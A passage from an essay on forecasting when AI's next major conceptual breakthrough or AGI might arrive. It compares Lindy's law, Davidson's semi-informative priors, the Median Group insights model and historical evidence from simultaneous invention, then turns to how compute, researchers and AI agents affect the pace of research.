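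All six rows use the same blog post and the same formula. They differ partly because they cover ideas of different sizes, and an idea as big as deep learning should be rarer than one as big as RLHF. A forecaster therefore has to decide how big the missing idea is before using the table, even though nobody can measure its size in advance.

The first and fourth rows show that two people who agree about everything that has happened in AI can still expect very different waits, depending on how they classify reasoning training. Someone who thinks it was as important as the transformer should count from 2024 and expect the next such idea in about two years, while someone who thinks it was a clever combination of known techniques should count from 2017 and expect to wait nine years.

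Alexander's list also omits everything between 1967 and 2010, including the 1986 backpropagation paper and the LSTM of 1997. That is understandable in a short sketch of the ancestry of LLMs, but it matters when the list is used as data. At the end of 2009, someone applying Lindy's law to the list would have counted 42 years since the last landmark and given the next one a 2% chance of arriving within a year. The list dates the next landmark, deep learning, to 2010. Counting from backpropagation would have raised the estimate to 4%, and counting from the LSTM to 8%.

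The gaps between the last four landmarks are seven, five and two years. Breakthroughs may be coming faster, or people may list too many recent ones because they remember them better and find it harder to tell which will still look important in thirty years. The list can also omit recent ideas, as a list made in 2017 might have omitted the transformer. If somebody has already published an equally important idea and nobody has noticed, the wait Alexander calculates is over.

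Using two events instead of one seems the best compromise for ideas as big as the transformer. Deep learning and the transformer are both uncontroversial choices, and the seven years between them are useful evidence that Lindy's law leaves out. Using both gives a median wait of about seven years and a 42% chance that the next breakthrough comes within five. Two events are still very little evidence, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 20%.

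### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, used a thought experiment instead of a list of breakthroughs. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much compute they are using and that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson asked what the person should believe in 2021. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

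His starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. Counting each of the 64 years between 1956 and 2020 as a failure, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI for 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. This is the same result as Lindy's law with 65 years elapsed.

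Laplace's rule gives absurd answers at the start of a research effort. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

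Sevilla and Erdil (2022) offer a correction for this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. *Survival Times and Probabilities* attributes the problem to the rule's use of separate trials instead of continuous time, and replaces the trials with a constant chance per unit of time, as in the Poisson process. By 2020 the choice of unit hardly mattered, since monthly trials give the same 20% by 2036.

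Davidson's solution was to replace the initial 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious work would succeed. If it is 1/m, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1 / (m + n)

He arrived at a value for m by looking at four kinds of past event:

- **Goals of serious scientific fields.** He listed 11 that researchers achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Successes are easier to remember than failures, so his cautious estimate was 1/300 and his optimistic one 1/50.
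- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming there have been two, and allowing for faster progress in modern times, he got a chance of less than 1/130 a year.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** He assumed there were ten and expected less than one success every twenty years, so he set a limit of 1/100 for each.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

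Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks the first is the most relevant. The last was already the least relevant, and the 2026 proofs have made it outdated. He settled on 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

With m = 300, the 64 failures reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4%. In effect, Davidson applied Lindy's law as if 363 years had already passed, of which 299 represent his belief that AGI would be hard and only 64 represent the failure to build it. So decades of failed attempts are a weak argument that AGI can't be near. Someone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

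### Start dates and trials

The choice of start year matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson considered 2000 because that is about when someone with a billion dollars could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. He also tried 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. Since technology hardly changed from one ancient year to the next, he weighted the years by technological progress. This turns the seven millennia before 1956 into 139 trials and gives a chance of 3.1%.

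The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson tried three: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. He used percentages because his uncertainty about how much work AGI would take spanned several orders of magnitude.

Davidson set up the second definition so that it would give the same answer as calendar years if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research as a whole. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years of trials. Compute had grown even faster. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 on each definition.

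| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight and assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a plausible range of 1% to 18% for 2036. He also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, which is now the relevant case, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, mainly because five of the sixteen years would be gone.

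### What the framework leaves out

The 8% and 4.6% figures both leave out relevant evidence. The person in isolation has never seen an AI system. Davidson presented his results as a starting point to adjust for other evidence, and in 2021 he thought the obvious near-term adjustment was downwards, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Anyone making the adjustment in December 2026 has to account for AI's new mathematical proofs and agents that can complete a day's worth of programming, and would surely adjust upwards.

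One commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless. The commenter saw no sense in talking about a "first trial", let alone in giving it a probability that affects all later trials. AI research did not literally consist of yearly trials starting in 1956. Davidson argues that the trials don't need to be real because they are a way to produce a curve of probability over time, and that other reasonable curves with similar inputs would give similar answers.

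He tested this by assuming that AGI requires several steps. That makes success in the first few years much less likely, as in the Erlang model. But he kept the chance of success within a century the same, so success in later years has to become more likely. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one step, 5.4% with two independent steps, and 6.9% with 100. Adding steps raises the estimate because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps researchers have already completed, and only one may remain.

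Knowing how many remain changes the answer completely. Davidson took Laplace's rule for each of several independent problems, all unsolved since 1956:

| Problems still unsolved | All solved by 2036 | All solved by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Davidson warns that someone who counts five missing abilities should not use the last row to dismiss AGI in the next decade, because it rests on the very strong assumption that the problems are independent. If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems, this model would treat the last three as no easier than if they had solved none. Progress on Russell's list is a good reason to doubt that assumption, since a few methods produced several of the abilities he thought would need separate breakthroughs. The model also should not apply 64 years of failure to all of today's gaps, because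 researchers have worked on some of them in their present form for only a few years.

### Davidson's objection to Lindy's law

Davidson also criticises expecting something that has lasted Y years to last about Y more. His example is a month-old building, which nobody would expect to stand for only another month, because most buildings last much longer. Laplace's rule and Lindy's law both leave out everything people knew before the period of observation began.

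In Alexander's case, the objection is that a forecaster in 2017 would already have expected the next transformer-sized idea to take years. If that forecaster's median was ten years, the median wait from 2026 is those ten years plus the nine that have passed, or 19 years.

Second, Davidson prefers to use one imaginary success in Laplace's rule, but he also finds half a success plausible, which would allow for more uncertainty about how hard the problem is. With half a success (k = 0.5 in the gamma formula), the chance of a successor to the transformer in the coming year falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 20. Davidson describes this as expecting another 2Y years, but the median wait is longer, rising from 9 years to 27. The time needed for a 25% chance rises from 3 years to 7.

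Davidson thinks Lindy's law gives waits that are too short, while Alexander uses it as an upper bound because research effort is growing. They disagree less than it seems, since Davidson also gets higher probabilities when he counts effort instead of years. He also accepts that Lindy's law is roughly right when something has already lasted much longer than anyone expected. For AI breakthroughs, the best reply to his objection is using the earlier knowledge he asks for. The gap between deep learning and the transformer was seven years, and including it shortens the median wait from nine years to about seven.

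### The Median Group's insights model

Some forecasters estimate progress by the fraction of necessary discoveries the field has already made, rather than by counting years. The Median Group built a model of this kind in 2018. It listed the insights since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, and fitted a straight line to the running total. The slope is the number of new insights per year, which the model assumes will stay constant.

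The date of AGI then depends on how many insights are still missing. If the field had found half of what it needs in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, the other half would take another 73 years. If it had found 90%, the rest would take eight years, and if it had found 5%, almost 1,400 years. Users can enter their own guess or use a Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail allows for the possibility that the field has hardly begun.

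According to Epoch AI, the model with the Pareto distribution gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median is after the year 3000. Davidson's model also implies a long wait, but its probabilities are higher, at 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

To see where such a distant date comes from, suppose the chance that the field has found less than a fraction f of what it needs is f^α. A constant number of insights per year then gives

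P(wait > t) = (73 / (73 + t))^α

This is the gamma formula again, with α in place of k. An α of about 0.23 roughly reproduces the reported results, giving a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050, 16% by 2100 and a median around the year 3430. It also implies an even chance that by 2018 the field had found less than 5% of the insights it needs, and a 35% chance that it had found less than 1%. With α = 1, which makes every fraction of insights found equally likely, the same list of insights and the same straight line give a 30% chance by 2050 and a median of 2091. The difference of thirteen centuries between the medians comes entirely from the assumption about how much is left to find.

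The model also predicts slow progress because the Median Group's definition of an insight leaves out compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore brings AGI no closer in the model, although much of the progress since 2018 came from using known ideas at larger scale.

In its 2022 review, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each of five forecasting models. The insights model got an average weight of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's and 0.50 for Cotra's. Two people gave it zero, and no one gave it more than 0.15. These are personal judgements from before ChatGPT. Davidson's model also forecasts from history, so the low weight wasn't a general objection to that approach.

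Epoch AI calls the straight line key to the model but gives reasons why it might bend either way. If researchers find the easy insights first, the line should flatten and AGI should take even longer. If more researchers and better tools produce insights faster, it should curve upwards. The two effects could also cancel out, as Alexander thinks usually happens when a field grows.

Choosing what to count is as much of a problem here as it was with Alexander's landmarks. A commenter on *A bear case*, a sceptical forecast of AI progress, cites a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contestants made training 15 times faster with 21 separate innovations, which changed almost every part of the model. On average, each one made training about 14% faster. None of them would be listed alongside the LSTM as a major insight, so the Median Group's count would have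 stayed the same despite the 15-fold speedup. The contest concerned only speed, and doing a known task faster isn't the same as gaining a missing ability. But if the missing abilities also come from many small steps, a list of major insights will leave out most of the progress towards them.

The most important input is the fraction of the needed insights already found. The best evidence about that fraction is what AI can do, which the model doesn't use. If a user guessed from AI's record in 2026 that the field had 90% of the insights it needs, and kept the assumption that insights accumulate at a constant rate from 1945, the wait would be nine years.

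## Simultaneous invention as evidence on how long ideas wait

When several people have the same idea at about the same time, the timing helps show whether earlier researchers lacked something they needed or overlooked an idea within reach. Counting past breakthroughs doesn't show this. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would probably have had it at about the same date.

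A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. It is good evidence that the idea was ripe, meaning that everything it depends on was available, so many people could have found it. The time between the discoveries also gives a rough estimate of how long the idea waited after becoming ripe. Suppose that independent discoverers of a ripe idea arrive as a Poisson process, which is how *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos* (2011) models proofs of a theorem. The average wait for the first discoverer then equals the average gap between the first and the second. If two discoveries are a year apart, the idea probably waited about a year, and would have waited about a year longer without its first discoverer.

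This estimate is biased towards short waits. Once a discovery is well known, nobody has a reason to make it again, so a rival who would have needed another ten years never appears in the record.

### Inevitability or luck

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the discovery of Neptune and the theory of natural selection. Ogburn thought that some inventions were probably inevitable. For example, once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to put a steam engine in a boat.

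The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with 264 cases. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are the ones that need explaining. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made again. According to Brooke, Merton also took scientists' anxiety about being first as a sign that many apparently unique discoveries would have been multiples if someone hadn't published first.

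Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in the same year that luck could produce much the same pattern. If 1,000 seekers each pick one of 1,000 ripe ideas at random, the chance that a given seeker misses a given idea is 0.999, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

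| Times found | Ideas in Price's model | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model fits Merton's cases well up to four discoverers. Of the 632 ideas that somebody finds, 264 have more than one discoverer, although no particular idea was certain to be found.

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, developed this into a general argument using the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen and each is small. If ideas have μ discoverers on average, the share with exactly k is

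P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Price's model sets μ, the average number of times a ripe idea is found, at 1. A historian can estimate μ from multiple discoveries alone, because the number of ideas found three times divided by the number found twice should be μ/3. Merton counted 51 ideas found three times and 179 found twice, which gives a μ of about 0.85. On that estimate, people miss 43% of ripe ideas and find 36% exactly once. The evidence that led Merton to call discovery inevitable is therefore also consistent with people missing many ripe ideas.

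If another 1,000 seekers picked at random from all of Price's ideas, only about 135 would remain unfound. Over time, then, chance affects when people find a ripe idea much more than whether they find it.

### Crowded ideas and neglected ones

Price assumed that every idea is equally attractive, which can't be right. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared Merton's cases with three larger collections, including 1,434 multiples that Simonton had gathered. All had a long tail and none followed a Poisson distribution, meaning that more ideas had many discoverers than chance alone would produce. For example, Merton had 11 cases with six or more discoverers, where Price's model gives less than one.

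Uneven attention would explain the tail. Suppose 900 of Price's seekers pursue 100 fashionable ideas, and the other 100 seekers choose among the remaining 900. Seekers will find nearly every fashionable idea, on average nine times each. But nobody will find about 805 of the other ideas, even though they are just as ripe.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, leave unusually good records of simultaneous discovery. Clancy's review of the evidence, *How common is independent discovery?*, describes work by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on a database where teams deposit their results before publication. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Overall, only 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers.

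Michaël Bikard searched for simultaneous discoveries across the life sciences. He treated two papers as reports of the same finding when later papers repeatedly cited them side by side in one bracket. This produced 10,927 pairs from a database of 29.3 million papers, and many of the pairs were published back to back in the same journal. The method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and the text of the citing papers is available, so the collection is better for studying simultaneous discoveries than for estimating how common they are.

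Clancy uses rates like Hill and Stein's to estimate how long an idea would wait if its discoverer dropped it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. For an important idea he assumes 10% a year, which lowers that chance to 12%. The 10% is illustrative, but there is good evidence that more people pursue important ideas.

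Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55%), at least two people or groups had seriously attempted the invention or described a version that could plausibly have worked. For 72 (38%), more than one attempt succeeded or nearly did. Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies are multiples. Potter's figures suggest that this claim is too strong, though multiples are clearly common among major inventions.

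Clancy worries about one exception, an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people will be looking for it. The transformer came close to being such an idea, since much of its first audience took it for a collection of hacks. Nobody published an obvious equivalent in 2017, and within a few years nobody needed to because the transformer was already in wide use. Merton might have called it a forestalled multiple, a discovery that others would have made if the first had not been published, but we can't check how long the field would have waited without it.

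### What the lists get wrong

Many entries on these lists group discoveries that were only loosely the same, or not very simultaneous. Ogburn and Thomas counted a theorem about hexagons that Pascal found in 1639, Maclaurin around 1720 and Bessel in 1820. Their entry for heredity lists Mendel in 1865 and three other scientists in 1900. The three rediscoveries suggest that the idea was ready to be discovered by 1900, but Mendel's work suggests that it may have been ready 35 years earlier, when hardly anyone noticed it.

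Rivals may also have learned from each other. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently started by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Li and colleagues are less strict. They look for highly cited papers that each displace the same earlier paper, so that later authors cite the new work instead of the old. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, even though Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

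Their method can also miss simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the citation index they rely on can hide one completely if either paper cites the other.

No list can include ideas that were ripe but nobody found, and for a forecaster this is the biggest gap. Long separations between groups of scientists provide some evidence about these missing ideas. Clancy cites research showing that scientists on opposite sides of the First World War worked on increasingly different subjects during the war instead of duplicating each other's results. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

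### Four cases from AI

Several ideas in AI were invented independently by different people at about the same time. For each, the table compares the time between the rival inventions with the time from an early statement of the idea to its wide use. The dates for wide use are judgements.

| Idea | Rivals | Gap between rivals | First statement to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1985 and 1986 | about 1 year | 16 years (1970–1986) |
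| Deep convolutional networks on graphics chips | 2011 and 2012 | about 1 year | 6 years (2006–2012) |
| Highway and residual networks | May and December 2015 | 7 months | about 1 year (2015–2016) |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 and January 2025 | 4 months | 3 years (2022–2025) |

**Backpropagation.** Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis, without applying it to neural networks. In 1974, Paul Werbos proposed using it for models that learn. Yann LeCun and David Parker each published a version in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought it into wide use, though only among researchers. These mid-1980s publications came so close together that they suggest the field would have been delayed by only a year or two without any one of these people. The mathematics, however, had been available for about 15 years.

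**Convolutional networks on graphics chips.** A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over an image. LeCun was training such networks with backpropagation by 1989, and a team at Microsoft ran one on a graphics chip in 2006. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used a much larger one to recognise traffic signs more accurately than people. AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest the following year. The AlexNet paper cited Cireșan's work, so the two weren't fully independent, but without AlexNet somebody would probably have won that contest with a similar network soon after.

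**Highway and residual networks.** By 2015 researchers knew that adding layers could make a network harder to train. Two teams solved this by letting information skip layers. If x is a layer's input and F(x) is what the layer computes, a residual network passes on

F(x) + x

A highway network passes on a mixture instead, T × F(x) + (1 − T) × x, where the network learns the value of T. The Microsoft team that proposed residual networks described highway networks as concurrent work. The team's simpler version became the standard, and transformers still use it. Conditions were ideal for simultaneous invention because many groups wanted deeper networks and could test a solution within days.

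OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both presented reasoning models and published their methods. OpenAI had already said that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, so the four months measure how fast competitors could follow, not how long they would have taken without o1. But the main idea was public two years before o1. In 2022, a method called STaR trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, using those that reached the right answer.

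Rivals were at most about a year apart in all four cases. This is partly a selection effect, because an idea without a rival can't be on the list. The cases are still evidence that when many AI researchers want to solve the same problem, the solution doesn't depend on any one person. The longer gaps in the last column show that an idea can be public for years before other people have the means, or the motive, to make it work.

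### Whether someone would already have found a better paradigm

These patterns suggest an argument against critics such as LeCun and Byrnes. If a much better paradigm than LLMs existed, the reward for finding it would be enormous, thousands of capable people would be looking, and one of them would have found it by now.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely get a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. But he lists some inventions that did come late: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

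Most of these are poor comparisons for AI. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that a delay should be counted only from when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for, and that a long delay in a niche such as luggage is not surprising. The chain reaction is evidence against Byrnes because it had to wait for the physics, as he partly acknowledges. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and within months teams in Paris and New York had independently shown that splitting releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

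AI itself offers a better example in ReLU, the simple function that Cohen thinks could have advanced the field by decades. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a neural network in 1969, but it became standard only around 2011. This shows that a large and motivated field can neglect a simple idea for decades, although ReLU wasn't a paradigm and much of its value would have been hard to see on small computers.

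Potter has also tried to measure such delays. In a study excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, he asked the AI model Claude when each of 166 major inventions could first have appeared. More than half appeared, on average, ten years or less after they would have been straightforward to invent. Among inventions since 1900, 75% came within ten years of that date and all came within 50. Some useful inventions, such as the safety pin, came much later than they needed to. Claude's dates are guesses, and the true delays are probably somewhat longer, because the list ends in 1970 and so leaves out anything that became possible in, say, 1930 but wasn't invented until 1990.

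The argument that someone would already have found a better paradigm also depends on how long it has been possible to find one. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that such a paradigm is ripe for discovery, and assumes a fixed chance each year that someone would find it if it is. The table gives the forecaster's updated odds that it is ripe if nobody has found it by the end of 2026.

| Ripe since | If the chance is 10% a year | If the chance is 2.5% a year |
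|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19% | 41% |
| 2020 | 35% | 46% |

Failure to find the paradigm is most informative if it has been within reach since the start of the deep learning boom and many people have searched for it. If few have, the failure is very weak evidence. Most AI researchers now work on LLMs, so a different approach may be neglected, like Price's 900 ideas, and Chollet has complained that LLMs draw effort away from everything else. The paradigm may also have come within reach only recently, perhaps because testing it at a useful size was previously too expensive.

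Large rewards don't guarantee speed either. Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He suggested that the eventual proof might be elegant, as the missing idea in AI might be. The hypothesis was proved in November, after 167 years, but the proof is 17 million lines long and wasn't a simple idea that everyone had overlooked.

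His strongest evidence is the human cortex. It learns from far less data than an LLM does, and decades of research haven't revealed how. This is good evidence that a better way to learn exists, but it doesn't show that the method is ready to be discovered, because neuroscientists may still lack the necessary instruments or concepts.

### When the clock starts

The failure to find a much better paradigm so far is therefore evidence that none has been within easy reach of many searchers for a long time. One could still exist but depend on something that isn't yet available. Potter notes that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, when it was almost certainly impossible to build with the available materials. Engineers didn't have a working transistor until about two decades later, and having more people with the same idea wouldn't have helped much.

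If all the prerequisites of a missing idea exist and many people are looking for it, the history of simultaneous invention suggests a wait of a few years, or perhaps a decade or two if the idea is easy to overlook. We can't use that history to estimate the wait when a prerequisite is missing, because competing inventors reach the idea only after the prerequisite exists.

Continual learning shows how hard it is to tell these situations apart while they are happening. Between the end of 2024 and February 2026, separate groups published Titans, test-time training for long documents and Doc-to-LoRA, all of which store what a model reads in its parameters. This looks like the lead-up to a simultaneous invention, but early work on the mechanical reaper could have looked the same. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at one between 1786 and 1831, according to Potter, and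 farmers still cut their wheat by hand for most of those 45 years.

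## Whether money, compute and AI researchers bring ideas sooner

Money can raise the chance of finding a new idea each year, though no sum guarantees one by a given date. People who think AGI is remote usually say that nobody can buy or schedule a new idea. AI companies nonetheless spend heavily on computers for testing ideas and on people to come up with them, and they now hand some of the research to AI agents.

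### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for compute over cleverness is Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sutton argued that breakthroughs since the 1950s, and more evidently since 2010, had come more often from methods that could use more compute. In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers had tried to capture how good players think and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on recordings beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

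Sutton's essay compares two kinds of idea, and somebody had to invent the winning ones too, so it doesn't show that compute can replace ideas, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. It also doesn't help much in choosing between methods that both learn from data, such as the LSTM and the transformer, even though the transformer makes far better use of large amounts of compute. Sutton thinks LLMs cover only part of intelligence, so he doesn't expect more chips to supply the rest.

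Compute can still help people find ideas, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments.

### What it took to test past ideas

Barnett estimated how much compute went into the original experiments behind his 36 innovations. A researcher limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test.

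However, among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If compute use kept growing at that rate until 2028, the median such innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP, several times what it took to train GPT-3.

This could mean that the remaining ideas take more compute to test, or that researchers run bigger experiments because they have the compute. Barnett suspects that people with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. His figures also leave out failed experiments, and often the later work showing that an idea still held up in large models. They are therefore better evidence that people need little compute to think of an idea than that they need little to recognise a good one. Small experiments understated the transformer's advantage, for example.

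### Whether automated researchers would run out of experiments

In 2025 this became a dispute about what happens when AI does the research. A company could then have the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute C and research labour L matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

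Research output = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here is what a thousandfold increase in labour does if compute stays the same:

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 2 | 266× |

If σ is low, almost all the new researchers wait for experiments to finish. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies, the best data available in 2025, but their results didn't settle the question. Labour could easily replace compute in one analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier.

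AI Futures Project's model assumes that compute for experiments limits progress. Adding this assumption made the group's forecast for superhuman coding AI about a year later. But one of its forecasters notes that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which the model leaves out. A shortage of chips won't much delay a missing idea that can be worked out mostly by thinking, but an idea whose value appears only in a very large model could go untested for a long time.

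### Ideas get harder to find

Adding people has limits of its own. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which starts from a simple identity:

Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine.

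Economists often write the same idea as

Growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. To keep growth steady while A doubles, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). A recent set of estimates for AI software gives β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40, so effort has to rise by about 65% with each doubling.

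Research effort in AI has grown a lot. Davidson found that the number of AI papers grew by 11% a year, and at that rate effort multiplies by about five in 16 years. If breakthroughs arrived at a constant rate over that time, each one took about five times as much work at the end as at the beginning. The number of papers is a rough measure of effort, since people can write more of them without having more ideas.

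It is also unclear whether more effort would produce a missing paradigm the way it increased chip density. Chip makers all knew what they were trying to improve. Most new AI researchers work on LLMs, so a fivefold increase in the field might add very little to the search for a different paradigm.

### Proposals on the shelf

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that this neglect could end quickly. As long as extra compute keeps improving LLMs, he writes, the leading companies won't risk pursuing an alternative. If scaling stalled, a few months of work on their existing proposals would be enough for progress to resume where it left off. In his view, new paradigms have tended to prove useful just when the old one stopped making good use of scale. He concludes that extrapolating current progress may be the best forecast even if LLMs never become AGI.

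This depends on a good proposal already existing. Suppose a company has 30 proposals, each with a 2% chance of working. If those chances are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one works. If all 30 share the same weakness, the chance is closer to 2%.

After commercial enthusiasm for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, neural networks took more than twenty years to take over, even though backpropagation was already well known. Alexander could fairly reply that neural networks lacked the compute and data that companies now have in abundance. But "a few months" is only enough time for a few large training runs, and a good idea can fail its first test because it needs supporting techniques that nobody has worked out.

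Companies are also exploring alternatives more than Alexander suggests. Google researchers have published Titans and Nested Learning, and investors have given LeCun and Sutskever billions of dollars to try something else. That makes it more likely that somebody will have tested a replacement before scaling stalls. It also means that people have already tried some of the remaining proposals without much success.

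### AI agents in the laboratories

AI is now adding to the effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

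AI agents are much better at some tasks than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also complain about the agents' research judgement. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

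An outside evaluation suggests that AI is speeding up progress overall. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

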